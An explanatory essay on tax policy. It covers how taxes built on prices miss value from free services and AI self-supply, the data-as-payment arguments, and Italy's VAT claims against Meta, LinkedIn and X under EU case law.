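# Taxing the value AI creates when most transactions carry no price

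## How taxes depend on prices, and what happens when there is none

Governments raise most of their revenue by taking a percentage of the money people and companies spend or receive, such as sale prices, wages and profits. Many widely used services are free to their users, including web search, social networks and the basic versions of AI chatbots. A business that does its bookkeeping with its own AI system also no longer pays an accountant, so there is no fee to tax. The debate over taxing unpriced value is about whether governments should tax cases like these and, if so, what they could apply a tax rate to.

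### What each tax is a percentage of

The tax base is the amount to which a tax rate applies. Payroll taxes, which fund social security in many countries, are based on wages, as is most of the income tax that employees pay. Business taxes are based on revenue minus costs. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Estimates of Federal Tax Expenditures for Fiscal Years 2023-2027* (2023), by the US Congress's tax staff, gives the formula as gross income "decreased by expenses incurred in earning the income". A retail sales tax is a percentage of the price at the till. Value added tax (VAT) is also a percentage of price, but businesses pay it in instalments along the chain of production.

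These taxes raise most of the revenue in the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries. In 2022, according to *Consumption Tax Trends 2024* (2024), social security contributions brought in an average of 24.8 per cent of tax revenue, personal income tax 23.6, VAT 20.8 and corporate income tax 12. Governments can set excise duties on goods such as tobacco and fuel by the packet or the litre, without needing a price, but these duties raised only 5.7 per cent. Poorer countries depend more on the prices of things sold. Taxes on goods and services supply on average over half of revenue in low- and middle-income countries and about a third in high-income ones, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*.

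More than 170 countries levy VAT, and the United States is the only OECD member without one. At a rate of 20 per cent, a sawmill that sells timber to a carpenter for 100 adds 20 of VAT, which it sends to the tax authority. The carpenter makes a table and sells it to a household for 300 plus 60 of VAT, then reclaims the 20 paid on the timber and sends the authority the remaining 40. The authority receives 60 in total, which is 20 per cent of the table's price before VAT. Each business has handed over 20 per cent of the value it added (100 for the sawmill, 200 for the carpenter). The household cannot reclaim the VAT it paid.

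The right to reclaim separates VAT from a plain tax on turnover. The IMF, the international lender that also advises governments on tax, gives the example of a tax at rate τ that every seller charges and nobody can reclaim. If the first firm's price is P and the second firm adds value V, the consumer pays (1+τ)[(1+τ)P+V]. The table then costs 384, against 360 under VAT, because the carpenter can't reclaim the sawmill's tax and the household pays tax on top of it. A carpenter who owned the sawmill would avoid the extra 24. Turnover taxes therefore reward firms for making things themselves instead of buying them, which matters more as AI makes it cheaper to do so.

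Economists use the term tax incidence for who ends up bearing a tax, as opposed to who sends the payment. If households refuse to pay more than 330 for the table, the carpenter has to cut the pre-tax price from 300 to 275, and the VAT on it is 55. The buyer bears 30 of that, by paying 330 instead of 300, and the carpenter bears the other 25. The OECD notes that the split depends on how buyers respond to a higher price and how sellers compete.

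### What the law accepts as a price

A business owes VAT on what it supplies "for consideration", meaning in return for something, in money or in kind. Article 2 of the European Union's 2006 VAT Directive sets this condition, and the EU's Court of Justice requires a direct link between the service and what the supplier receives for it. Wolters Kluwer's *VAT and Public Radio and Television Activities* describes how the court applied this test to Bulgaria's public television in 2021 (case C-21/20). Viewers pay nothing, and the broadcaster receives its subsidy regardless of how many watch. The court held that the subsidy was not consideration for the programmes.

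A business can owe VAT on something it gives away. When it gives away goods on which it has reclaimed VAT, Article 16 treats the gift as a sale, except for samples and gifts of small value. Article 26 taxes a free service only if it is for the private use of the owner or staff, or for another purpose outside the business. So a carpenter who reclaimed VAT on the wood for a table owes VAT if he gives the table away. A company that gives away search results to sell advertising, or chatbot answers to win subscribers, is acting for its business and owes none, unless the user's data counts as consideration, which lawyers dispute.

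Income tax has a similar but deliberate gap. The economist Henry Simons defined income in 1938 as the market value of what a person consumes plus the change in that person's wealth. Tax statutes cover much less than that. *Technology, Markets, and the Income Tax Frontier* (2024), a US law review article, gives two practical reasons: a market provides a value for computing the tax, and a sale provides the cash to pay it. Accordingly, the baseline the US government uses to identify tax breaks, described in the Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*, counts income only when it is "realized in exchange".

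Corporate tax also depends on place. In most countries the government may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, essentially a fixed physical presence such as an office or a factory. *Taxation of Information and the Data Revolution* (Brauner, 2024) traces the problems with this rule back to radio. In 1942 a US appeals court ruled that the United States could not tax a broadcaster in Piedras Negras, just over the Mexican border, because the company had no physical presence in the US. Congress later wrote a special rule for international communications, but that too required a fixed place of business in the country. The US Supreme Court dropped the physical-presence test for state sales taxes in 2018, though not for income tax. *Tec(h)tonic Shifts* (Aslam and Shah, 2020), an IMF working paper, describes how online selling has strained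 the permanent establishment rule by letting companies do business in a country without a physical presence there.

### Three kinds of unpriced value

In a zero-price exchange, a company supplies a service for no money and usually gains the user's data or attention, as search engines and social networks do. Eyal-Cohen (2023), in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, describes a company whose free antivirus program collected its users' browsing habits, which the company then sold. A giveaway is a free service that investors or other customers pay for, such as the free tier of a chatbot, and the user need not give anything in return. In self-supply, a firm or household produces for itself, for instance with AI, what it would otherwise buy.

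A giveaway can become a zero-price exchange without the user noticing. This happens with a free chatbot once its maker trains new models on the conversations or sells advertising beside them.

| | VAT | Income and payroll tax | Corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-price exchange | Misses the service to the user | Miss the user's benefit | Reaches the supplier's profit, but often not in the user's country |
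| Giveaway | Misses the service to the user | Miss the user's benefit | The cost of the free service reduces taxable profit |
| Self-supply | Misses the work | Lose the wages of whoever did the work before | Reaches the saving, if the firm keeps it as profit |

Suppose a firm replaces an outside accountancy practice that charges 100,000 a year with an AI system that costs 10,000 a year to run. The firm's taxable profit rises by 90,000, unless competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers. The practice loses 100,000 of revenue and will eventually pay less in wages, so income and payroll tax fall. VAT hardly changes, because the firm would have reclaimed the VAT on the accountants' bill.

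Many countries exempt bank lending from VAT. A business that makes exempt sales cannot reclaim the tax on the purchases behind them, so a bank saves money by doing the work in-house. The IMF lists this bias against outsourcing among the drawbacks of exemptions. To prevent distortion of competition, Article 27 of the EU's VAT Directive lets member states tax a service that a business performs for itself as if the business had sold it. No equivalent rule covers households. When a family uses a chatbot in place of a paid tutor, the tutor's fee disappears from the income tax base, and from the VAT base where tutoring is taxable, and company profits may not rise to make up for it.

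When a product has no price, some of its value goes to users as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its user and what the user pays. At a price of zero, everything the product is worth to the user is surplus. Some value also goes to suppliers as economic rent, which is profit above the return needed to draw the investment. Aslam and Shah compare user data with oil and find that their rents have different sources. Oil earns rent because it is scarce, but data does not run out when someone uses it, and any large rents come from the near-monopoly position of the companies that collect it and their ability to keep others from using it. The distinction between rent and surplus matters for tax design because a government can in theory tax a rent tied to one place without driving the activity away, while a tax on consumer surplus would have to come from people who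 have received no money.

### Housework, barter and free broadcasting

Unpriced value is much older than the internet, and legislators chose not to tax most of it. A barber who earns $30 and spends it on a haircut has $30 of taxable income, but if he cuts his own hair instead, he owes no tax on the benefit, even though it is also $30 of income on Simons's definition. Lawyers call such benefits imputed income, and the largest examples are housework and living in a home one owns. *Technology, Markets, and the Income Tax Frontier* describes how measured output and taxable income rose in the United States over the past century as women moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs, partly because work that had always had value now had a price. Self-supply with AI would push in the opposite direction by moving services from the market back into the firm or the home.

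Two parts of the US government disagree about whether excluding imputed income from tax is a tax break. The Treasury Department's *2025 Tax Expenditures* (2026) puts the exclusion of homeowners' imputed rent at $151.6 billion, though repeal would raise a different amount because people would change their behaviour. The Joint Committee on Taxation does not list the exclusion as a tax break. It considers imputed income so hard to measure that leaving it out "may be regarded as an administrative necessity".

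Barter is taxed, unlike home cooking. Under the US tax agency's guidance, the IRS's *Topic no. 420, Bartering income*, a plumber who fixes a dentist's pipes in return for a filling must report the filling's fair market value as income. Valuing the filling is no easier than valuing a home-cooked meal, but if barter were exempt, people would have a reason to swap services instead of selling them, and the tax would fall on those who could not find a swap. The authorities do not pursue every case, though. Organised barter exchanges must report their members' trades, but a babysitting cooperative run by neighbourhood parents does not count as an exchange.

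Free search and social media resemble both barter and imputed income. Aslam and Shah call the arrangement "digital barter", since users provide data and receive a service. Yet each trade is tiny and the user receives no cash from which to pay tax, which are the same reasons for not taxing imputed income. I don't think the barter label settles the matter, because the rule for plumbers and dentists exists to protect a market in paid services, and it is far from clear that people use free search to avoid paying for a taxed alternative.

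### The same difficulty in competition law

Competition authorities also have trouble when there is no price. To judge whether a company has market power, they commonly ask whether enough customers would leave if its price rose by 5 or 10 per cent. The test does not work for a free service, because a percentage increase in a price of zero is still zero. *The partial data barter trades of the digital economy*, an article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, treats the discount on a digital product as the company's payment for the customer's data. It argues that such trades make it harder to measure the economy and to assess competition between firms.

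### Four points of disagreement

Proposals for taxing unpriced value, and arguments for leaving it alone, divide on four questions.

Aslam and Shah point out that user data has no spot market like the one for oil, and that the same data can be worth more to one firm than to another. A government that cannot value the data has to tax a substitute, such as revenue or the number of users, which may be a poor measure of the data's value.

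Free services, and work that people and firms do for themselves with AI, reduce tax revenue if they displace paid work and paid sales. They may reduce it only a little if they mostly add to what people already buy, or if the savings show up as taxable profit.

The supplier of a free service might bear a new tax itself, out of its economic rents. The tax might also raise the price of advertising, and through that the price of whatever the advertisers sell, or lead the company to start charging its users.

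A country acting alone may struggle to tax a foreign company whose service its residents use. It often has no right to tax the company's profits, because the company has no permanent establishment there. If it designs a tax that avoids this obstacle, the company may withdraw the service or pass on the cost, and the company's home government may retaliate.

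## The view that existing taxes already reach free services

Someone pays for most free services, and governments already tax that money. Advertisers buy space beside search results and subscribers cover the cost of free accounts, so the payment becomes company revenue, profit and wages. On this view, the lack of a price between supplier and user is no reason for a new tax. *Transacting in Data*, by the US tax scholar Thimmesch (2016), reports that Google earned over $67 billion from advertising in 2015, about 90 per cent of its revenue. According to the paper, the OECD thought that year that it mattered little whether swapping data for a service was barter or a free good, because governments would tax the value once the company turned the data into advertising income.

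### A hundred euros of advertising

Suppose a retailer buys 100 euros of search advertising in a country with 20 per cent VAT. It pays the search company 120 and reclaims the 20. The other 100 is a business cost like rent, which the retailer recovers by charging its customers 100 more in total, plus 20 of VAT. If people using the search engine had paid 100 for their searches instead, they would also have paid 20 of VAT.

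If the search company spends 45 of the 100 on wages and 25 on suppliers and keeps 30 as profit, governments can also tax those wages and that profit, whether the money came from advertisers or users.

Someone who never goes online still pays a little for search when buying advertised shoes. But if competition keeps the retailer from raising its prices, the advertising cost comes out of its profit, and the state collects no extra VAT.

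### Where the chain breaks

The advertiser may sell in another country. A Portuguese hotel that advertises to people searching in France charges Portuguese VAT when they come to stay. France receives no VAT from that sale, although its residents used the search engine. French hotels that attract Portuguese guests offset some of this, so the loss is largest for countries whose residents see many foreign advertisements and whose own firms sell little to foreign customers.

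The platform may book its profit elsewhere, often in a low-tax country. Thimmesch gives the example of a company that uses a foreign subsidiary to collect Americans' data and sell the advertising. Tax treaties may stop the United States from taxing the subsidiary if it has no permanent establishment there. Even if it has one, US rules may treat the advertising income as foreign because they assign it to the place where the work is done. This arrangement doesn't avoid VAT, since the retailer's customers still pay it.

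Some of the value may also appear first in the company's share price. When a foreign shareholder sells, her own country taxes the gain, if any country does, and the rate may be low. In 2012 about four-fifths of OECD and BRIC countries (Brazil, Russia, India and China) taxed capital gains more lightly than ordinary income.

Existing taxes miss more of a free service when investors fund it. Suppose a company spends investors' money on answering questions for free. Governments tax the engineers' wages and the suppliers' profits, but they collect no VAT on the answers because no customer pays for them. The company can usually use its loss to reduce the tax on later profits. Sometimes the free service leads users to buy something later, and governments collect VAT on those sales. The game *Clash of Clans* is free to download, but players spent $1.8 billion on upgrades in 2014. If the company fails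 before it finds paying customers, governments never collect that VAT.

### Why governments leave the user's gain alone

Users often get more value from a free service than advertisers pay for it. Existing taxes don't reach that surplus, but they don't reach the surplus on paid goods either. A shopper who values a coat at 200 euros and buys it for 150 pays VAT only on the 150. Defenders of the present system see no reason to treat the surplus from a search engine differently.

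One objection to taxing the value of free services is that, as with housework, the user receives no cash to pay the tax and the service has no market price. Economists can estimate the value of a free service from the time people spend on it, but Thimmesch doubts that a tax office could use the figure. Someone who earns $20 an hour and spends half an hour on Facebook probably wouldn't pay $10 for the break.

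To collect the tax, the platform would also have to monitor closely who each user was and how much they used the service, but many sites accept false names and an internet address may identify a household rather than a person. Relying on people to report their own use would not work well. Thimmesch cites an estimate that Americans complied on only 44 per cent of the income that nobody else reports or withholds tax from.

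Lawmakers would then have to decide which exchanges to include. Two parents who compare notes on children's shoes are trading data, and so are two doctors who email each other about a treatment. The tax would also be unfair because, among people with internet access, those on lower incomes use the internet more for leisure, so it would fall harder on them. Thimmesch compares the tax to taxing the imputed leisure of the poor while leaving the leisure of the rich untaxed.

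The same reasons apply to AI used at home. A tax office would have as much trouble valuing a holiday plan that a family got from a chatbot as one the family made itself. The reasons apply less to companies, whose savings from AI may show up as taxable profit.

### The hidden-subsidy argument

Thimmesch accepts most of these obstacles but argues that there is still something to tax. US tax law covers "all income", and in 1955 the Supreme Court read this to include any clear gain in wealth that the taxpayer controls. The law taxes barter, such as the plumber's swap with the dentist, as if each side had earned a cash fee and then spent it.

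He splits the use of a free social network into the same two steps. Facebook could pay people to take part in research and separately sell them access to its network. The research payments would undoubtedly be income, and he sees no reason to treat them differently when Facebook pays in access. The exemption for gifts does not apply, because the company is acting in its own interest. The exemption for benefits too small to track, such as office coffee and doughnuts, comes closer, but people use email and social networks every day. State sales taxes generally cover sales for any kind of consideration, so a swap for a taxable digital product would be subject to sales tax as well.

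Thimmesch concludes that governments give data an implicit tax preference over cash by not collecting these taxes. Suppose a privacy-minded email service costs 10 euros a month plus 20 per cent VAT. A user with a marginal income tax rate of 30 per cent has to earn about 17 euros to pay for it. A user who gives a rival service data instead of money doesn't have to earn anything extra. A company that paid users cash for their data would face the same disadvantage, because users would owe tax on the cash, while free access is not taxed in practice.

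The reply is strongest when applied to the company's side of the swap. If a platform had to report data as income on receipt, it could deduct the same amount as a cost when it later made money from the data. Its total taxable profit would be the same, though the timing and the country might differ. When nobody can value bartered goods, US law already postpones the tax until the recipient turns them into money, and Thimmesch acknowledges that taxing advertising income has this effect.

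Households as a group pay for free search through the prices of advertised goods, which they buy out of taxed wages and with VAT on top. The total subsidy is therefore smaller than the email example suggests, at least where advertisers pass on their costs. But one person who moves to a paid service does not make advertised goods cheaper, so each user still has a tax reason to choose the service that collects data. I think this is a better argument for worrying about privacy than for expecting a large new source of revenue.

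Thimmesch concludes that governments should keep the corporate income tax, because it is probably the most direct way to tax the value of data, but change the rules on which country may apply it. He is also open to new taxes, including ones with lower rates for companies that protect their users' data.

### Whether income tax can handle information at all

Brauner goes further and argues that the problem lies in income tax itself. To apply it, an official has to identify what someone received, decide whether it is income, value it, classify it and, in cross-border cases, assign it to a country. He thinks information makes every step difficult. If a data company sells a shop a profile of local consumers, the shop may be paying for the raw facts, the links between them, the work of organising them or the analysis. The law may treat each of these differently, and private law has not settled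 who owns information. He rejects the claim that taxing Google's swap with its users would be impractical, calling it an after-the-fact excuse.

Brauner's own example answers much of his argument, because the shop pays the data company in cash. Corporate tax usually applies to that cash without anyone deciding exactly what the shop bought, and tax offices have long taxed sales of customer lists in the same way. Classification matters more when the buyer claims a deduction, when a tax incentive is available or when the sale crosses a border. Governments also cite impracticality as the reason for not taxing housework, so they did not invent that excuse for Google. Brauner has shown that income tax handles unpriced swaps badly and can assign cross-border income to the wrong country, but not that it fails whenever a company sells information for money.

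### Subscriptions, usage fees and free tiers

Paid AI services are the easiest case for the no-new-tax view, especially in Europe. EU rules tax electronic services sold to consumers in the country where the customer lives, even if the supplier is American, so a subscriber in Paris pays French VAT on a chatbot. A business that buys the same service, or pays by the token (the small unit of text AI companies usually bill by), accounts for the VAT itself and can normally reclaim it. The state then collects the tax through the prices of whatever the business sells, as it does with advertising.

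*What's New in the World of AI and State Tax?* (Eisenstein and Caissie, January 2026) found no US state with a tax on AI itself. Instead, states apply their sales taxes according to whether the customer is buying software, information, data processing or advice. More than twenty states tax software that customers use online, but it is not clear that a chatbot fits that category. Customers type questions and get answers while the model runs on the provider's machines, so they may be buying the answers rather than the use of a program.

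| Place | Treatment of paid AI services |
|---|---|
| Indiana | A July 2025 ruling treated chatbot access as a service outside the sales tax |
| Illinois | A September 2025 letter reached the same result for the state's sales tax |
| Chicago | Has applied its lease tax to AI platforms since October 2023, when the rate was 9 per cent |
| Kentucky | Taxes ready-made software and online access to it, with or without AI features |
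| Maryland | Has taxed many data and IT services since July 2025, at 3 per cent |

The Indiana result could change if the provider added downloads or permanent rights of use, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). Kentucky's guidance, summarised in KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026), is that tailoring output to each user does not make an AI product custom software, which is treated differently. Kentucky has also extended its sales tax to data brokering, so it now taxes some sales of data for cash (PwC, 2026).

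American states rarely charge sales tax on lawyers' and accountants' fees. In a state that taxes chatbots as software, a household may therefore owe sales tax on AI advice but not on the same advice from a person. In other states it may owe nothing on either. The claim that existing taxes reach paid AI is thus much stronger in the EU than in the United States, where states would first have to fill gaps in their ordinary sales taxes.

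Most chatbot users do not pay. In December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, and about 1.2 billion weekly users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that roughly one in twelve users pays. In February, OpenAI had counted over 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in fifteen.

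Advertising is starting to cover part of the cost of free services. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief defended putting advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports the company's forecast that an $8 plan with advertising would lift its consumer subscribers to 122 million within a year. If a European subscriber moved from a plan at 20 euros before VAT to one at 8, the VAT at 20 per cent would fall by 2.40 euros a month. The state would recover that amount only if advertisers paid the 12-euro difference and passed the cost on to customers in the same country.

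The free tier without advertising is still outside VAT. Subscribers' fees may cover some of its cost, in which case the VAT on those fees also taxes that part, and investors pay for the rest. Under Thimmesch's reading of US law, a chatbot that keeps its users' conversations would be taxable, at least in states that tax online software, but the tax office would still have to value the conversations.

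Opponents of a special AI tax think these gaps do not justify one. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, points out that taxes on particular goods usually raise small and volatile sums, and calls it misguided to base policy on the assumption that extreme disruption is imminent. According to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a narrow AI tax would raise too little to change the path of US debt, and Congress should instead tax capital income more effectively, which would still mean higher taxes.

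The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* argues, more optimistically, that labour and capital in the United States already face similar top federal rates of about 40 per cent, so income that moves from workers to shareholders does not escape tax. But the figure for capital combines corporate tax with the tax shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains. Pension funds are generally exempt from the shareholder tax, and foreign investors generally owe no US tax when they sell their shares.

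## The view that data is a payment subject to value added tax

Italy's tax authorities argue that users pay for social networks with their personal data, so the networks are selling a service and owe VAT on it, regardless of any tax governments also collect on the advertising. This would need no new tax, only a broader reading of VAT, which every EU country already levies. In March 2025 Italy's Revenue Agency used this argument to claim a total of about 1.04 billion euros from Meta, LinkedIn and X.

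### Italy's argument and the three cases

Italy argues that Facebook's service has the consideration that Article 2(1)(c) of the EU's VAT Directive requires, because users provide personal data in exchange for it. A person who registers accepts terms that let Meta, Facebook's owner, use their personal data commercially, and Meta opens an account for them. Nobody gets an account without accepting the terms, and Meta could not pay for the network without earning money from the data. Italy concludes that the two are bartering, with each making a supply to the other, as the plumber and the dentist do under US income tax.

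Only Meta's side of the swap produces VAT revenue. Private users are not in business, so they owe no VAT on the data they provide. The EU VAT Committee's *Guidelines resulting from the 111th meeting of 30 November 2018* (2019) make an exception for people who use staff or equipment as a trader would. The Committee consists of national and European Commission officials who advise on how to apply the VAT rules. A business with an account could reclaim any VAT on it, so the revenue would come from personal accounts.

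EU rules tax electronic services where the consumer lives, so Italy can claim VAT on Italian accounts even though an Irish subsidiary runs Facebook in the EU. Italy does not need to show that Meta has a permanent establishment there. But users pay no cash from which Meta could take the tax. Meta would have to pay it from its own funds, as the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal points out in *Personal Data as Consideration* (2025).

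Milan prosecutors began investigating Meta at the request of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which pursues fraud against the EU budget. Cardone (2023), in *Internet services in exchange for user data*, puts the first claim at 870 million euros for 2015 to 2021. The Revenue Agency later asked for 887.6 million from Meta, about 140 million from LinkedIn and 12.5 million from X, according to Pakistan Today's *Meta, X and LinkedIn appeal unprecedented VAT claim by Italy*. All three companies appealed to a first-instance tax court in July 2025. Knobloch notes in *Meta, X and LinkedIn defend themselves against Italy's tax demands* that Italy had always settled such claims with technology companies before.

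Apparently no court had ruled on the appeals by December 2026, and no Italian judge had referred the VAT question to the EU courts. Italian tax disputes can pass through three levels of court. TechRepublic's *Meta 'Strongly Disagrees' That It Owes Italy $1.03B in Taxes* reports that a full trial can take up to ten years.

The Milan prosecutors also treated the unpaid VAT as a possible crime. The law firm Clifford Chance objects in *Potential implications of the tax and criminal proceedings on the Meta case* (2025) that a court may convict people only if they could have foreseen that their conduct was criminal, and that nobody had read the VAT rules this way before.

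Some supporters of the tax also doubt that present law is clear. Turco (2025), in *Disposizioni in materia di applicazione dell’imposta sul valore aggiunto alle prestazioni digitali*, a bill in the Italian Senate, blames the disputes on the lack of a clear and explicit legal basis and proposes to supply one. As worded, the bill covers only suppliers established in Italy, which may leave out the Irish companies that run the largest networks. EU law also governs the meaning of consideration, so an Italian statute could not settle it alone.

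### The barrel organ and the free bank account

In the *Tolsma* case of 1994 (C-16/93), a man played a barrel organ on a street in the Dutch town of Leeuwarden and held out a tin to passers-by. The tax office wanted VAT on the coins. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that no VAT was due, because the passers-by had not asked for the music and could give whatever they liked, or nothing. It held that VAT applies only if the two sides have a legal relationship in which each provides something in return for what the other provides, and the payment is the value actually given for the service. Bulgaria's television subsidy lacked this direct link.

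Later cases show when the court treats a payment as consideration. When Portuguese phone customers had to pay the remaining monthly fees after leaving a contract early, it treated the fees as consideration for the right to use the service. It ruled that a levy that makers and importers of blank discs paid to compensate copyright holders in Poland was not consideration, because the copyright holders supplied them with nothing in return. VATupdate's *EU VAT Committee WP 1118* (2025) lists both among the rulings that the Commission cited when it considered Italy's argument.

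A Facebook account passes the first half of the test, because Meta and the user have a contract. It has more trouble with the second half, because Meta offers the same network to someone who posts every day as to someone who signs up and never returns, even though the first user gives it far more data. In this respect the data resembles the coins given to the organ player, who played the same music however much people gave. Alvarez & Marsal add that users consent passively instead of trading their data, and that the two sides never agree on what it is worth.

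Italy could reply that users pay by giving permission to use their data, and that the amount of data that follows is secondary. A museum that charges at least one euro and invites visitors to give more is plainly selling entry, even though those who give more see the same pictures as everyone else. Permission to use data is like the one-euro minimum, because no user gets access without giving it. Most shops also sell to everyone on the same terms.

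An EU ruling from the same year as *Tolsma* supports this reply. Empire Stores, a British mail-order company, gave a free item to new customers who supplied satisfactory information about themselves, and another to customers who introduced a friend. The court held that the company gave the item in return for the introduction, because it would have owed nothing without it. So personal information can be consideration, even when it comes from a private person. But Empire Stores had bought the items at a known price, and a social network has no such price for its accounts.

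British judges have also found a hidden payment in a free service. ING offered savings accounts in the UK without charging fees, and in 2017 the Court of Appeal, applying EU rules, held that the bank was supplying them for consideration. Alvarez & Marsal describe the customers' deposits as payment in kind. The tax authority wanted to establish an exempt sale, which would stop ING reclaiming VAT on its purchases, so nobody had to calculate VAT on the deposits. Unlike data, a deposit is a sum of money, and a bank can cover the cost of a free account by paying less interest, so the interest rate is one place to look for the price. The case is good evidence that "free" accounts can involve payment, but it is little help in valuing a user's data.

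### The VAT Committee's three scenarios

Germany put the question to the VAT Committee in 2018. The members agreed unanimously that a free internet service is not taxable if the company offers it to all users on the same conditions, regardless of the "quantity and quality" of the data each provides. Italy's representatives therefore accepted the position that Italy now wants to narrow. The Committee's guidelines do not bind member states.

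Italy went back to the Committee in 2025 with a narrower claim. It argued that some platforms now reduce the service for users who restrict their data, and that this creates the direct link that a uniform service lacks. The Commission replied in Working Paper 1118, dated 11 November 2025, which distinguishes three designs.

| Design | Commission's view | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same free service | No direct link, so no VAT | Deciding whether the service really is uniform |
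| Users who restrict their data get less | A direct link is possible, case by case | The loss of features may be purely technical, and the value is hard to find |
| Users pay a subscription | VAT on the fee | The fee does not reveal what other users' data is worth |

The Commission also suggested that changing the law might be better than stretching it. Alvarez & Marsal's *Data as Consideration* concludes that the Commission's paper significantly weakens Italy's case. The law firm Ashurst is more cautious, warning in *The EU VAT Committee's response to Italy on “Free” Tech services* that tax offices may still pursue platforms whose features depend on privacy settings. These views are compatible, because the paper undermines only the broader claim that any free registration is a taxable barter, which press reports describe as the basis of the Italian assessments. Italy might still win over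 particular features if it showed that Meta or LinkedIn withheld them from users who refused to share data.

The Commission wrote the working paper to obtain the opinion of the Committee's members, so it is not the Committee's answer, despite Ashurst's title. The members discussed it at their 128th meeting that November. They had not published the minutes when Alvarez & Marsal wrote, and any conclusion they reached would not bind Italy or the courts.

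The uniformity test favours networks that give users less control over their data. A network that demands the same broad permissions from everyone, and turns away people who refuse, offers a uniform service and owes no VAT on it. A rival that lets users hold data back, but removes some features when they do, may owe VAT. Data protection law does limit how much the first network can demand.

Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, has since taken a broader view of payment in a case that is not about tax. A German consumer association is challenging a 2015 registration page that described Facebook as free. According to the Court's press release of 19 November, *Advocate General Medina* (2026), she proposes that giving personal data and agreeing to its commercial use should count as a form of payment under consumer law. Under her proposal, a company could call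 its service free only if it used the data solely to provide the service or to meet legal duties.

Medina looks for economic value and a definite link between the payment and the service, which is close to the test in *Tolsma*. She does not require the service to vary with the amount of data. If the judges adopt her reasoning, Meta will find it harder to argue that offering everyone the same terms means nobody is paying.

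Italy cannot rely on the opinion yet, because the judges have only begun deliberating and do not have to follow her. The consumer rule is meant to stop misleading advertising, and a court can apply it without putting a monetary value on the data. Questions from national courts that concern only VAT now go to the EU's General Court, so different judges would probably decide the tax question.

### What the tax would be a percentage of

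EU judges value what each side contributes to a barter by what the other side was willing to spend to get it, not by an estimate of its market price. In *Empire Stores*, that was the price the company had paid for the free item. In a 2001 case about gifts from the media group Bertelsmann to members who recruited others, it was the cost of the gift, including delivery. By analogy, the value of a user's data would be what Meta spends on the user's account. According to Ashurst, Italy uses this base and would tax the cost of providing the service to Italian users.

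Italy has changed its general rule for barter twice. Until the end of 2025, the tax base was the "normal value" of the goods or services, meaning their ordinary market price. From 1 January 2026 it was the supplier's cost, according to EY's *Italy makes indirect tax changes through 2026 Italian Budget Law* (2026). Tax advisers asked which costs to include and how to treat old equipment that had lost value. Il Sole 24 Ore's newspaper article *Nella permuta Iva ora prevale il valore soggettivo versato* (2026) describes the cost rule as hard to reconcile with Article 73 of the VAT Directive, under which the base is whatever the supplier receives as consideration.

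In May, Parliament replaced the rule with Law 88 of 2026, which sets the base at the monetary value the contract gives to each supply, but never less than the supplier's total costs at the time. Certifico's *Modificazioni apportate in sede di conversione al decreto-legge 27 marzo 2026* reproduces the official text. Confindustria, Italy's main business federation, had asked Parliament to clarify the base, as it explains in *Legge n. 88 del 2026* (2026). The same wording will enter Italy's new VAT code on 1 January 2027. VATupdate reports that companies still lack guidance on which costs are attributable.

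These changes affect ordinary barter, such as a hotel that swaps rooms for advertising, but they do not settle whether exchanging data for access is barter. If it is, the tax would be based on the cost floor, because a social network's terms put no monetary value on the account. The claim against Meta concerns earlier years, when normal value applied, but normal value is also based on cost when a service has no comparable market price. Turco's bill would use normal value, which Italy dropped for barter within two weeks of the bill's appearance.

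In an invented example, a network has 35 million Italian users and spends 30 euros a year on each. If that spending is the tax base, VAT at Italy's standard rate of 22 per cent is 6.60 euros per user, or 231 million euros in total. The network also earns 50 euros a year per user from advertising and offers a version without advertisements for 6 euros a month, or 72 euros a year, before VAT. The tax would be much higher if either of these amounts were the base.

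| Tax base | Euros per user per year | VAT per user at 22 per cent | VAT on 35 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the service | 30 | 6.60 | 231 million |
| Advertising revenue | 50 | 11.00 | 385 million |
| Price of the version without advertisements | 72 | 15.84 | 554 million |

The first row is close to an estimate from the real case. Milan prosecutors used a model to estimate Meta's unpaid VAT for 2021 at 220 million euros, according to Fortune (2023), citing Reuters. That implies a taxable base of 1 billion euros, or about 29 euros for each of 35 million users.

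As a tax base, cost has the best support in EU case law, and tax offices can audit it, but they would have to decide which costs to attribute to the user. If 10 of the 30 euros paid for the system that places advertisements, Meta could argue that this part serves advertisers. The base would then fall to 20 euros and the revenue to 154 million. Most of a global network's spending on engineers and data centres also serves many countries, so Italy's share would depend on an accounting rule. A company that halved its costs would halve its VAT even if its users' data earned as much as before.

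Advertising revenue is a closer measure of what the data brings in, but advertisers also pay for space and attention, and some advertisements need no personal data. Italy already collects VAT on much of this money through the prices of advertised goods, so a charge on access would tax it twice, except where advertisers sell abroad or absorb the cost.

The 50 euros may already include the tax. The EU court held in 2013 that an agreed price includes VAT if the contract does not mention the tax and the seller cannot recover it from the buyer. A free network cannot realistically bill its users for the tax. On this reading, the VAT is about 9 euros per user instead of 11, and the total falls from 385 million to 316 million euros.

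The Commission rejects the subscription price as a measure of what the exchange of data for service is worth, even though it is what the company charges someone who won't accept that exchange. Ashurst explains that the subscriber may be paying to avoid advertisements while the company goes on collecting the same data. The few who subscribe are also likely to be those who dislike advertisements most, so the price they pay would overstate what the exchange is worth to everyone else.

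Asking users how much they value the service would not solve the problem either. Economists run such experiments, but VAT is based on what the supplier receives, which excludes consumer surplus.

### How easily companies could avoid the tax

A company can respond to the Commission's second scenario by redesigning its product. Ashurst advises platforms to separate privacy choices from features wherever possible, keep a stable set of core features for everyone, and link any additional tiers to a money subscription. Where refusing data unavoidably removes a feature, the firm advises platforms to document the technical reason. It also recommends that contracts not describe permission to use data as consideration for the service.

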